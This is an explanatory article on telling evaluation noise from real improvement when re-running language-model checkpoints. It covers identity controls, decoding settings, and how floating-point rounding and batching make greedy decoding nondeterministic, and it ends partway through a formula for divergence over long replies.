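# Re-running Model Checkpoints to Separate Evaluation Noise from Real Improvement

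## What goes into a benchmark score, and what does repeating the evaluation show?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Developers of language models use benchmarks to track a model's progress during training. At intervals they save a checkpoint, which is a copy of the model's weights (the billions of numbers that training adjusts), and test it. A revision number or a hash (a short fingerprint computed from the files) identifies the exact weights. The model's name alone does not, because a compressed version with rounded weights may have the same name and behave differently.

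Suppose the old checkpoint scores 70% on a benchmark of 200 questions, the new one scores 72%, and the team reports a gain of two points. The team has run the old checkpoint only once, so it doesn't know whether that checkpoint would score 70% again. Airbnb's *From weeks to a day*, which describes the company's own evaluation system, lists possible explanations for a two percent change: the model improved, the judge (a second language model that marks the answers) drifted, the reference answers changed, or some combination of these. Following one question through the whole process shows why a score can change while the weights stay the same.

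### From the question to the score

GPQA-Diamond is a benchmark of 198 hard multiple-choice science questions with four options each. Suppose the correct option for one question is C. A program called the evaluation harness runs the test by building the prompt, calling the model, extracting the answer and computing the score.

The harness first puts the question and its options into a prompt template, a standard text with gaps for them. Templates differ even for a test this simple. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently, compared several public templates. The one in OpenAI's simple-evals library has an instruction to think step by step and finish with a line that gives the letter. One template in EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness also prompts step-by-step thinking but doesn't specify a final line.

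The prompt then goes to the inference engine, the software that computes the model's outputs. Common examples are vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp. A tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks, and replaces each with a number. The engine uses these numbers and the model's weights to calculate a logit for every token in the model's vocabulary. A token's logit is its raw score as the next piece of text. A standard formula called softmax converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one.

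Decoding is the choice of one token from all these candidates. Suppose the reply so far ends in "Answer:" and only two continuations are likely, C with a logit of 5.2 and B with 4.9. Their probabilities are about 57% and 43%. Greedy decoding, which evaluators usually request by setting the temperature to zero, always picks the token with the highest logit, here C. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so it picks B about 43% of the time. The decoding settings are the parameters that control this choice and determine when the reply ends. Greedy decoding removes the random draw, but small numerical differences between runs can still alter the logits.

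The engine adds the chosen token to the text and computes new logits for the next position, repeating this step for each token in the reply. Each step depends on all the tokens before it, so one different choice early on can lead to different reasoning and a different answer letter. Generation stops when the model produces a special end token, the text matches a stopping phrase, or the reply reaches the token limit. If the limit cuts the reply off before the answer letter appears, the harness marks the question wrong, even if the reasoning was good.

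Next the harness extracts the answer from the reply, usually with a regular expression, a pattern for matching text. A pattern written to match "Answer: C" finds nothing in "I would go with option (C)". Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, gives an arithmetic example in which a correct 18 can appear as "$18", as "18.0" or at the end of a sentence, and a rule written for one form can miss the others. The harness then compares the extracted letter with the answer key and records a 1 or a 0. Answers that are harder to compare need more complex grading. Coding benchmarks run the model's program against tests, and some other benchmarks pass the reply to a judge model.

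Finally, the harness averages the marks over all the questions to estimate pass@1, the probability that a single attempt at a task succeeds. One attempt at a question can only score 1 or 0, even if the model gets that question right three times out of four. Averaging several attempts brings the estimate closer to 0.75. Epoch AI reports that evaluators usually average 8 to 32 runs for GPQA-Diamond.

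Each of these stages can change the result, so Verma recommends reading a score as a statement that this checkpoint produced this number with this prompt, engine, extractor and workload. A comparison of two checkpoints must keep the prompt, engine, extractor and workload the same.

### Five runs of the old checkpoint

The team with the two-point gain now runs the old checkpoint four more times on the same 200 questions, with the same settings. The invented scores below include the original 70%.

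| Run | Score | Distance from the mean, in points | Distance squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 68% | −2 | 4 |
| 3 | 72% | +2 | 4 |
| 4 | 72% | +2 | 4 |
| 5 | 68% | −2 | 4 |

The mean is 70%. The distances are in percentage points, the difference between two percentages. A rise from 70% to 72% is two percentage points, or four more correct answers out of 200. It is also a 2.9% increase relative to the starting score, so "a 2% improvement" is ambiguous.

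The standard deviation measures the spread as roughly the typical distance of a run's score from the mean. For the old checkpoint, the squared distances add up to 16. We divide this by four, one less than the number of runs, because the mean comes from the same five scores, which makes them look slightly less spread out than they are. The result is 4, and its square root is 2, so the standard deviation is two points.

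The old checkpoint reached 72% in two of its five runs, so the new checkpoint's 72% no longer looks like much of an improvement. The new score also comes from a single run, and another run might give 70% or 74%. Because both scores vary, the gap between two single runs is less certain than either score alone.

If the five runs had scored 70, 70.5, 70, 69.5 and 70, the standard deviation would have been about 0.35 points, and a two-point gain would have been much larger than that. But five runs give only a rough estimate of the spread. If scores are normally distributed and five runs have a standard deviation of 2 points, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation is about 1.2 to 5.7 points.

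### The identity control

Re-evaluating the same checkpoint under the same recorded configuration is an identity control. The experimenter deliberately changes nothing, measures how far the score moves anyway, and compares any claimed effect with that movement. If the score moves by two points, a two-point gain is weak evidence that a new checkpoint is better. This doesn't show that the new checkpoint is no better, since the improvement may be real and the experiment too coarse to detect it.

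Changes of this size occur in practice. Epoch AI ran gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond, where two percentage points equal about four answers. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80% across various prompts and temperatures, but Epoch saw variation in the same range with the implementation unchanged, so the settings may not explain the spread.

Money often limits how many times an evaluator can repeat a run. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026), researchers ran each of eight baseline set-ups three times and used the standard deviation of pass@1 as the noise floor, the variation to expect from repetition alone. They ran 15 modified set-ups once and judged each against the noise floor of its matching baseline. This saves a lot of computing, but the researchers acknowledge that it assumes the modifications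 don't change the amount of randomness. They repeated the runs for nine other modified set-ups, including one on the noisiest baseline and two whose single-run effects were borderline.

*Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) applies a stricter rule. It does not report an effect as an improvement if it is smaller than the sum of the two systems' ranges, where a range is the highest score minus the lowest across repeated runs. The old checkpoint in the toy example has a range of four points. If the new one had the same range, the threshold would be eight points, well above the gain of two. The paper describes the rule as conservative and does not offer it as a substitute for a proper statistical test when enough runs are available.

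An identity control depends on a record of what must stay the same between runs. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from an international network of government evaluators, advises recording the model version, the provider, the exact code version, the prompt templates, and the inference and scoring settings, along with the full logs. Anything the record omits can vary between runs and add to the measured spread. Five runs on one machine in one afternoon may agree closely, but if a team is comparing a score from March with one from June and the engine was upgraded in between, the spread of those five runs doesn't measure the upgrade's effect. To separate that effect from a real improvement, the team has to run the old checkpoint again in June on the June software.

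### Errors that repeat every time

Repetition reveals only the part of the error that varies. The JCGM, the joint committee that maintains the international vocabulary of measurement, defines random error as the component that varies unpredictably when someone repeats a measurement. What remains is systematic error, which stays constant or changes predictably. In the simplest case:

measured score = true score + constant error + random error

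Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, illustrates the difference with a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, so its readings are perfectly consistent but wrong.

A benchmark can have the same kind of error as that thermometer. Suppose the old checkpoint answers 73% of the questions correctly, but the extractor misses a correct letter in 3% of all replies because the letter is in brackets. Individual runs will scatter around 70%, and the average of a thousand runs will be very close to 70%. More runs make the estimate more precise, but they don't remove the three-point error. A mistaken answer key or a token limit that always cuts off the same long replies would cause similar errors.

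A constant error that affects both checkpoints equally lowers both scores but doesn't change the gap between them. An error that affects them differently can change the gap. If the only change in the new checkpoint is that it ends more replies with "Answer: C", the extractor will read more of its correct answers, and its score will rise by two points with no gain in scientific knowledge. That increase would persist however many times the evaluation was re-run. Reading the replies is a better way to find the problem, and NAAIMES recommends reading failed transcripts partly because formatting errors do not show up in an average.

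Whether an influence counts as random or constant depends on whether the evaluator holds it fixed. The Stanford AIMS Lab chapter opens with a colleague who re-runs an evaluation the next day and gets a different ranking after small changes to the prompt template, the random seed and the choice of human annotators. An identity control keeps the template fixed, so any advantage the template gives one checkpoint becomes part of the constant error, and only a test with other templates will reveal it.

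### Re-run noise, data noise and training noise

Re-run noise is the variation in score between repeated evaluations of one checkpoint on the same questions. The five runs between 68% and 72% show this noise, and the standard deviation of two points measures it. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls it prediction noise, a broader term that can also include differences from prompt formatting or training. Averaging over more runs reduces re-run noise.

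Data noise is the uncertainty that comes from testing a model on one finite set of questions rather than another, equally good set. In Wang's example, two models answer the same 100 true-or-false questions. Model A gets 50 right and model B gets 52. Each model gives the same answers every time, so an identity control would show no change. But on a new set of 100 similar questions, A's score would typically shift by about five, the standard deviation in this case. B's lead of two is too small to show that it is the better model. The example treats a benchmark's questions as a sample from a much larger, unseen population of possible questions, an idea that Miller (2024) applied to language models in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*.

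Whether data noise matters depends on what the score is used for. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on the questions in the test) from generalized accuracy (performance on the wider universe of similar questions). For benchmark accuracy, re-run noise is the uncertainty that matters. Wang compares this case to a driving theory test whose questions are all public, where the aim is to know those particular answers. Most benchmark scores are used as evidence of a general ability, so data noise matters too, and re-running the same 200 questions does not reduce it, however many times they are run.

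Training noise arises before the evaluation begins. Suppose a team trains a model twice with the same method and data, changing only the order of the data. The final checkpoint scores 70% in one run and 72% in the other, and each checkpoint gets exactly the same score every time it is tested. The gap between the two checkpoints on these questions is real, but it comes from luck in training. Scores can also bounce up and down between neighbouring checkpoints within a single training run, and *Signal and Noise* (2025) tests whether averaging over intermediate checkpoints smooths this out.

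Re-running fixed weights measures only one of the three kinds of noise, re-run noise. That may be most of what a team needs to choose between two finished checkpoints for a known set of tasks. A claim that the new checkpoint is more capable in general must also account for data noise, and a claim that the new training method is better requires results from more than one training run.

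## What do fixed decoding settings control, and what do they leave open?

Re-run noise comes partly from how the engine chooses tokens, and an evaluator can limit that part by fixing the decoding settings. Fixing each setting removes a different source of variation, though some settings have no effect under greedy decoding. A fixed setting can still spoil the test if its value is badly chosen.

### Temperature

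Temperature changes the probabilities from which the engine draws. The engine divides every logit by the temperature T before applying softmax, so a token i with logit z_i has the probability

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. In the multiple-choice example, the likely continuations after "Answer:" were C with a logit of 5.2 and B with 4.9. Adding a third candidate, D, with a logit of 3.2 gives these probabilities:

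| Token | Logit | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 5.2 | 53.3% | 63.8% | 100% |
| B | 4.9 | 39.5% | 35.0% | 0% |
| D | 3.2 | 7.2% | 1.2% | 0% |

A lower temperature widens the gaps between the logits, which moves probability towards the most likely token. The formula is undefined at zero, so engines use greedy decoding when the temperature is set to zero. Very small positive temperatures can cause numerical errors, so vLLM raises them to a set minimum and issues a warning.

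Fixing the temperature keeps this formula the same in every run, but at T = 1 the engine still picks B in about 39% of draws, and a reply of several hundred tokens takes several hundred draws. Two checkpoints can also differ in randomness at the same temperature. If training has widened the gaps between the new checkpoint's logits, its replies will vary less than the old one's, so each checkpoint needs its own identity control.

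### Top-p, top-k and penalties

Top-p, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to at least p, and discards the rest. At T = 1 with a top-p of 0.9, C and B together reach 92.8%, so D drops out and C's share rises to 57%. Top-k keeps a fixed number of tokens instead. A top-k of 2 would also keep C and B here, but it would keep a second token even at a step with only one sensible continuation. vLLM has a third filter, min-p, which discards tokens whose probability is below a chosen fraction of the most likely token's. These filters prevent very unlikely choices, but the draw among the remaining tokens is still random.

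Two engines with identical settings can keep different candidates if they apply temperature and top-p in a different order. With a top-p of 0.95, D stays in if the engine calculates the cut-off at T = 1, because C and B together fall short of 95%. If the engine applies a temperature of 0.5 first, C and B together reach 98.8% and D drops out.

At temperature zero, vLLM switches off top-p, top-k and min-p but leaves the penalties on. These lower the logits of tokens that have already appeared, to discourage repetition. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* gives the formula for two of them:

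new logit = old logit − (count × frequency penalty) − (presence penalty, if the count is at least 1)

The count is the number of times the token has already appeared in the reply. Suppose the model's reasoning has used the token C three times and B once, and the frequency penalty is 0.2. C's score falls from 5.2 to 4.6 and B's from 4.9 to 4.7, so greedy decoding now picks B. The rule is the same in every run, but its effect depends on the text so far. It could hurt a checkpoint that discusses the right option at length more than one that answers immediately. vLLM's separate repetition penalty also covers tokens in the prompt, which on a multiple-choice test include the option letters. By default, vLLM sets the frequency and presence penalties to 0 and the repetition penalty to 1, which has no effect on the scores.

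### Seeds

A computer produces "random" numbers with a formula, and the seed is the formula's starting point, so the same seed gives the same sequence. In a simple sampling scheme at T = 1, C covers the range from 0 to 0.533 and B covers the range from 0.533 to 0.928. If the next random number is 0.60, the engine picks B. With the same seed and the same probabilities, it will pick B again.

The seed controls only these draws. Greedy decoding doesn't make any, so changing the seed does almost nothing there. Even under sampling, a fixed seed may not guarantee the same draws. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* that a different order of computation can alter the sequence of random numbers. Two checkpoints can also choose different tokens from the same draw because their probabilities differ. A draw of 0.60 may select B for one and C for the other, and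 from then on the two replies have little in common.

A fixed seed can defeat the purpose of re-running a checkpoint. According to vLLM's *Reproducibility*, the engine's seed defaults to 0, which keeps results consistent between runs even when the temperature is above zero. A team that launches five sampled runs with this default may get five nearly identical results, and their small spread will understate the re-run noise. The team should use a different seed for each run and record all five seeds.

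An exact replay, the opposite goal, requires more than a fixed seed. vLLM's developers put speed first and don't guarantee reproducible results by default. Users can turn on batch invariance, which stops other requests from affecting a result. If they run vLLM from their own script rather than as a server, they can make its scheduling deterministic instead. Either way, results are reproducible only on the same hardware and vLLM version.

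Hosting companies make weaker promises about repeatability. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* reference page now marks the seed as deprecated and offers only a best effort to repeat replies. Replies may carry a "system fingerprint", a code for the configuration that produced them. In another guide, OpenAI says it may update this configuration a few times a year, and that replies occasionally differ even when the seed, settings and fingerprint all match. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI models through Azure, warns that such differences are "not uncommon" and that larger token limits generally make replies less repeatable. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* also offers only a best effort, and the service uses a random seed unless the developer sets one.

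### Token limits and stop strings

NVIDIA, which hosts models for developers, notes that the model has no information about the token limit and that generation stops when it reaches the limit. The model therefore can't shorten its reasoning to fit.

Verma measured the effect with Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, on GSM8K, a test of 1,319 school-level maths problems. Verma raised the token limit from 8 to 1,024 and kept the weights, prompts, greedy decoding and extraction rules the same.

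| Token limit | Strict accuracy | Replies that hit the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.08% | 100% |
| 16 | 1.36% | 100% |
| 64 | 2.27% | 100% |
| 128 | 4.85% | 99.1% |
| 256 | 51.55% | 59.2% |
| 512 | 92.04% | 3.0% |
| 1,024 | 93.18% | 0.2% |

If outputs were capped at 8 tokens, almost every answer would be wrong, however many times the evaluation was re-run. The runs in an identity control would agree closely, but their scores would not measure the model's ability in maths.

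In a further sweep, Verma found no benefit from token limits above 1,024. Accuracy was 93.25% at 1,024 and 2,048 tokens and 93.18% at 4,096. Raising the limit from 1,024 to 4,096 increased the average reply only from 290.4 to 293.3 tokens, although Verma did not measure how long the rare longest replies became. Verma also repeated the 512-token setting in this sweep and got 91.96% instead of 92.04%, a difference of one answer, even though both runs used greedy decoding and the same engine version.

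A token limit that suits one way of answering may not suit another. When Verma switched on Qwen3-8B's thinking mode, in which the model reasons at length before answering, the reasoning used all 256 allowed tokens in every reply and left no room for an answer. Accuracy was 8.4%.

Truncation can also make a checkpoint look more capable when it only writes shorter answers. Suppose two checkpoints are each right in 90% of the replies they finish. Under a tight length limit, the old one finishes 50% of its replies and the new one 70%. If cut-off replies all count as wrong, the scores are 45% and 63%, and the 18-point gain comes entirely from shorter answers. The same limit can hide real progress if a checkpoint has learned to solve harder problems by reasoning for longer.

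If users face the same limit, the checkpoint with shorter replies is more useful to them, but it has improved in efficiency, not mathematics. To tell the two kinds of improvement apart, an evaluator needs each checkpoint's truncation rate, the share of its replies that hit the limit. Verma recommends raising the limit on a separate set of questions until truncation is close to zero and the score levels off, then repeating this calibration whenever the model, task, prompt or reasoning mode changes.

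Stop strings end the reply when the model produces specified text. They are useful when a model would otherwise answer the question and then invent another. But Modular, which makes inference software, warns that a stop string that also occurs in normal text can cut off valid answers. If a blank line ends the reply, a checkpoint that has learned to put blank lines between its reasoning steps will be cut off before it gives an answer. vLLM also removes the stop string from the returned text by default, so if the stop string is a closing tag, an extractor that looks for that tag won't find it.

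### Reasoning effort

Many hosted reasoning models have a setting for how much to reason before answering. OpenAI's levels run from "none" through "low", "medium" and "high" to "max", though not every model supports all of them. Fixing the level keeps the request constant, but the number of reasoning tokens can still differ from run to run, and "high" may mean something different in the next version of a model. Reasoning tokens also count toward OpenAI's token limit, so a higher level can leave fewer tokens for the visible answer.

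Leaving out the effort setting is riskier, because defaults differ between versions. GPT-6.1 Sol defaults to "medium", according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*. In *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user who tested the models lists "none" as the default for GPT-5.2. A script that runs both models without setting effort would therefore compare GPT-5.2 with reasoning off to GPT-6.1 Sol with reasoning on.

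Sometimes the evaluator can't hold the effort setting constant. GPT-6 Astra doesn't support an effort of "none", and OpenAI advises developers who used that level to switch to "low". OpenAI also tells them to remove temperature and top-p from any request whose effort is not "none". An evaluator therefore can't request greedy decoding from GPT-6 Astra and has to sample repeatedly instead.

### Identical settings with different effects

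A record such as "temperature 0.6, limit 2,048" describes what the evaluator requested, but the engine or hosting service may fill in missing settings, reformat the prompt or discard some of the instructions.

Missing settings are the easiest of these to overlook. Many models come with a file of recommended settings. Together AI's *Where can I locate the default parameter values for a specific model?* gives a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.9 for Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta. vLLM's *Generative Models* says the engine now applies this file by default when the user doesn't specify sampling settings. In an earlier version, users had to request the file explicitly, as the example script in vLLM's *Basic With Model Default Sampling* does. Upgrading vLLM can therefore switch an unchanged script from vLLM's defaults, a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 1, to Meta's values.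 In the three-token example, this change raises the probability of C from 53% to 62%.

Token limits have defaults too. NVIDIA's hosted version of ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B defaults to a limit of 2,048 tokens and a temperature of 1.1. vLLM's sampling settings default to a limit of 16 tokens, and Qwen3-8B scored 1.36% at that limit in Verma's test.

A chat template changes the input by wrapping the prompt in special tokens that mark which text comes from the user and where the model's reply should begin. In vLLM, the "chat" function adds the model's template and the "generate" function doesn't, so the same question can reach the model as two different token sequences and produce different logits from the first step. vLLM's developers warn that base models, which haven't been trained for conversation, may perform poorly with a chat template. If a team uses the same format to compare a base checkpoint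 with a later one that has had that training, the format may suit only one of them.

Hosted services may also ignore or reject a setting. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many companies' models, states that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores temperature, top-p and top-k. A script that requests temperature zero could therefore finish without an error and wrongly log greedy decoding. OpenRouter also ignored its reasoning-effort setting for Claude 4.6 and newer models until June 22, 2026, so the same script may have run at different effort levels in May and July. According to LiteLLM, a similar tool, Claude Fable 5.1 instead returns an error for any non-default temperature or top-p, which alerts the evaluator to the problem.

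### Greedy decoding or repeated sampling

Where both methods are available, evaluators commonly use either a single greedy run or the average of several sampled runs. A greedy score is the share of questions the model gets right when it takes the most likely token at every step. A sampled score instead estimates pass@1, the probability that a single reply is correct, at a given temperature.

Greedy decoding and sampling at temperature 1 can rank checkpoints in opposite orders. For example, a test might have 100 questions, each with two one-token answer options. Checkpoint X gives the right answer a probability of 55% on every question, while checkpoint Y gives it 95% on 80 questions and 5% on the other 20. Under greedy decoding, X gets 100 questions right and Y gets 80. Under sampling, X gets 55 right on average and Y gets 77.

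| Checkpoint | Greedy score | Expected sampled score at T = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| X | 100% | 55% |
| Y | 80% | 77% |

Greedy decoding ranks X first because X always gives the correct answer slightly more probability than any other, while sampling ranks Y first because Y usually gives the correct answer a high probability. Both scores are accurate. Rankings can differ between two temperatures for the same reason, so lowering the temperature to reduce noise also changes what the test measures.

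Evidence is mixed on whether greedy decoding or sampling is better for tracking checkpoints. In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) compared greedy decoding with sampling at a temperature of 1 on Norwegian text-generation tasks. They tested 11 checkpoints from each of six small models and judged each set-up by whether scores rose during training, whether scores were clearly above chance, and whether the ranking of the models stayed stable between checkpoints. Sampling won 64% of the comparisons in which only the decoding method differed, but the best complete set-up used greedy decoding. The result covers only one language and base models with two billion parameters, early in their training. It also concerns how steady the signal is, which does not establish that the tasks measure the right thing.

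In a separate comparison on multiple-choice tasks, Qian and colleagues found that two set-ups ranked the six models in largely opposite orders. The set-ups differed in question format and several scoring rules, not in decoding, so the result shows how much a ranking can depend on the evaluation method but doesn't isolate the effect of greedy decoding.

For teams with enough computing power, Yuan and colleagues recommend sampling over several runs and reporting the mean accuracy, average reply length and error bars. For a single greedy run, they recommend calculating with 32-bit numbers to reduce rounding differences. If users will receive sampled replies, the developer's recommended temperature is a sensible choice because the score then reflects what they will get. Greedy decoding suits a product that uses it, or a quick check of many checkpoints when money is short.

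The choice between greedy and sampled decoding also affects what an identity control measures. Repeated greedy runs show only the variation that remains without random draws. Repeated sampled runs with different seeds also include the variation from sampling different answers, and Yuan and colleagues caution that the resulting standard deviation mixes this variation with numerical error.

| Setting | What fixing it controls | What still varies |
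|---|---|---|
| Temperature above 0 | How logits become probabilities | The random draws, and how random each checkpoint is at that temperature |
| Temperature 0 | Removes the random draws | Small numerical differences in the logits |
| Top-p, top-k, min-p | The rule for discarding unlikely tokens | The draw among the remaining tokens, and the order in which engines apply the steps |
| Penalties | The rule for discouraging repetition | The size of the effect, which depends on the text so far |
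| Seed | The sequence of random numbers, where the engine or service supports it | The logits, and the order of computation |
| Token limit | The maximum length of a reply | The share of replies cut off, which can differ between checkpoints |
| Stop strings | The text that ends a reply | How often that text appears in a valid answer |
| Reasoning effort | The level requested | The number of reasoning tokens, and the meaning of a level in different models |

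## Why can a checkpoint give different answers at temperature zero?

Repeated runs of one checkpoint at temperature zero often produce different texts, even though greedy decoding involves no random draws. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) describes a test in which the open-weight model Qwen3-235B received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, with replies of 1,000 tokens. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

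All 1,000 replies were generated with the same weights, prompt and settings, and they were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd token they diverged, with 992 giving Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight giving it as "New York City". The differences came from rounding, which can change with the number of other requests a server processes at the same time.

### Rounding depends on the order of addition

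Computers store weights and logits as floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. Suppose a format keeps three significant digits and a program has to add 1,000 + 4 + 4 + 4, which is exactly 1,012. If the program adds from left to right, it gets 1,004, rounds this to 1,000, and loses the other two fours in the same way, so the result is 1,000. If it adds the numbers in two pairs, the first pair rounds to 1,000 but the second makes 8, and the total of 1,008 rounds to 1,010.

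Real formats are binary but have the same problem. Language models commonly run in BF16, a 16-bit format with 7 bits for the digits after the leading one. FP16, another 16-bit format, has 10 such bits, and the 32-bit format FP32 has 23. Yuan and colleagues give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0. The next number after 1 in BF16 is about 1.0078. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043, which is just enough to round the total up to 1.0078. If it adds them to 1.0 one at a time, each is too small to change the total, which stays at 1.0.

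FP32 gives the same answer in both orders for these three numbers. But for 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2, its two results differ in the last digits, so extra precision makes the errors smaller without removing them.

### Other requests can change the order

A model calculates its logits mostly by multiplying large matrices, and each entry in the result is a sum of many products. Kernels, the small programs that run on a GPU, divide this work among the GPU's cores. How they divide it depends on the size and shape of the input, including the batch size, which is the number of requests the engine processes together.

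With a large batch, every core has enough work to calculate whole sums by itself. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so a kernel may split each sum into segments, give them to different cores and combine the partial results. These are the two ways of adding 1,000 + 4 + 4 + 4, which are both valid but can round differently.

Inference engines batch whatever requests are waiting, so the batch size depends on how busy the server is. One user's traffic can therefore change another user's result, even though no text passes between them. When a team runs a benchmark on its own GPU, the other questions in the benchmark can change the answer to a given question in the same way.

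Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, used single GPUs to run three models on four benchmarks with greedy decoding. They repeated each run with different seeds, which should have made no difference. In ten of the twelve combinations of model and benchmark, between 6% and 25% of the texts differed between two repeats. The researchers attribute the differences to changes in which questions shared a batch.

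### Do parallel threads cause the differences?

A common explanation is that GPU cores finish in an unpredictable order and the GPU adds their results as they arrive. Yuan and colleagues, for example, say thread scheduling determines the order of addition. If that were the main cause, even a request that the engine processed alone could give a different result each time.

Thinking Machines argues that this explanation is wrong for ordinary text generation. Some kernels add results in the order they arrive, using an operation called an atomic add, but computing a model's logits normally involves no atomic adds. There is usually enough work for each core to compute complete sums, and when a kernel has to split a sum, it can combine the parts in a fixed order with little loss of speed.

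The company supports this with two short tests. It multiplied the same pair of matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, and every result matched to the last bit. It then multiplied a single row by a matrix, first alone and then as part of a batch of 2,048 rows, and got different results for that row. A server that received the same requests in the same batches would therefore give the same results every time. Users see variation because they can't control the other requests. Other processors can have the same problem, since they can also change their order of addition with the batch size.

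Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, tested the same question on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open-weight model. They gave it fixed passages of text and recorded which token it ranked first at each of 32,640 positions. They ran every passage alone, ran it alone again as an identity control, and then ran it in a batch of 32. Because the text was fixed, a change in the top-ranked token at one position could not alter the text that followed.

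The second solo run gave exactly the same top token at every position. Batching changed the top token at 62 of the 32,640 positions, or 0.19%. All 62 were among the 1,405 positions where the top two logits were less than 0.05 apart. These results are strong evidence for the batch explanation, at least on the hardware tested, because random timing would have affected the solo runs too.

It also shows how an identity control can mislead. A team that repeats a benchmark with exactly the same batches may measure no re-run noise, then get a different score when the server is busier. The control has to include the range of server loads that the real comparison will involve.

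A team can also miss the effect by accident. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty varied the length of the passages and counted how often batching changed the gap between the top two logits:

| Passage length in tokens | Batch of 8 | Batch of 16 | Batch of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 53.8% | 54.8% | 54.8% |
| 384 | 53.5% | 54.3% | 0% |
| 512 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At 512 tokens, the kernels happened to add numbers in an order that gave the same result for every batch size. A researcher who tested only that length would conclude that the model was fully repeatable. The pattern is specific to one model, one GPU type and one set of kernels, so using 512-token passages isn't a reliable way to avoid the problem. A published flip rate is therefore hard to interpret without the passage length and batch size.

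### Near-ties turn small shifts into different tokens

Most rounding differences are too small to change which token has the highest logit. In BF16, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that batching typically changed the gap between the top two logits by about 0.08, and by no more than 0.375 in 99.9% of cases. In the multiple-choice example, C had a logit of 5.2 and B had 4.9, so a shift large enough to close the 0.3 gap would be rare.

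A near-tie needs a much smaller shift. Yuan and colleagues compared two greedy replies to the same question and looked at the first token that differed. The model gave these probabilities at that point:

| Next token | First reply | Second reply |
|---|---|---|
| know | 49.75% | 46.64% |
| have | 43.91% | 46.65% |
| need | 3.18% | 3.39% |

The first reply continued with "know" and the second with "have". The probabilities in the first reply correspond to a logit gap of about 0.12 between the two words. In the second reply the gap was almost zero, and "have" was more probable by only 0.01 percentage points.

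Rounding the logits to BF16 can also create exact ties. Between 16 and 32, BF16 can represent only multiples of 0.125, so two slightly different logits may become equal. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied 59 maths prompts for which a small model gave different replies in BF16 and FP16. For 30 of them, the top two logits were exactly equal in BF16 at the step they measured. Software usually breaks such a tie by choosing the token that comes first in the vocabulary, regardless of which answer is better.

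Near-ties are uncommon, but a long reply has many positions where one can occur. Cooper and colleagues examined 2.6 million positions in greedy replies and found that the top two logits were within 0.1 of each other at about 1% of them, and within 0.001 at about one in 10,000.

More precise formats reduce the number of flips by making the shifts smaller. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty ran the same 32,640 positions in three formats on one type of GPU:

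| Format | Bits after the leading digit | Smallest non-zero shift in the gap | Token flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 7 | 0.0625 | 320 |
| FP16 | 10 | 0.0078 | 45 |
| FP32 | 23 | 0.000001 | 0 |

Each extra fraction bit halves the distance between neighbouring numbers. FP16 has three more fraction bits than BF16, so its smallest shift should be eight times smaller, and the measured ratio was 8.00. FP32 has another 13, so its smallest shift should be 8,192 times smaller than FP16's, and the measurement matched that too.

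Flips can still occur in FP32, even if none have been observed. Cooper and colleagues found that, for small gaps, the share of positions at risk is roughly proportional to the size of the rounding error. Making the error ten times smaller therefore gives about ten times fewer flips, but no level of precision guarantees that there will be none.

Rounding also affects sampled runs. If only two tokens are likely and one has probability p, a small change δ in the gap between their logits changes that probability by about p(1 − p)δ, which is 0.25δ at 50% but only about 0.01δ at 99%. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) observed this pattern in *Beyond Reproducibility* when they batched the same prompts with different sets of other prompts. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably, and those near 0 or 1 varied much less. The pattern was similar in four models and on both NVIDIA and Huawei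 hardware. A checkpoint that gives one token a probability near 1 at most steps should therefore be less sensitive to batching than one that often spreads probability over several tokens.

### One changed token can change the rest of the reply

Once one reply contains "have" where another contains "know", the model is continuing different texts, so its later logits can differ by far more than a rounding error.

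In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) measured how soon replies to the same prompt diverge. They ran 350 chat prompts through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct one at a time, then again on a server handling several requests at once, with 512-token replies in both runs. The two replies to a prompt typically matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference, and some matched completely. After the first difference, most pairs differed again almost immediately.

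The chance of a difference grows with the length of the reply. Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *MarginGate*, compared batched replies from five models with fixed reference replies. They counted only the steps up to the first difference and found flips at 0.3% to 1.3% of them. If every step has the same independent chance p of a flip, the chance that a reply of L tokens changes somewhere is

1 − (1 − p)^L

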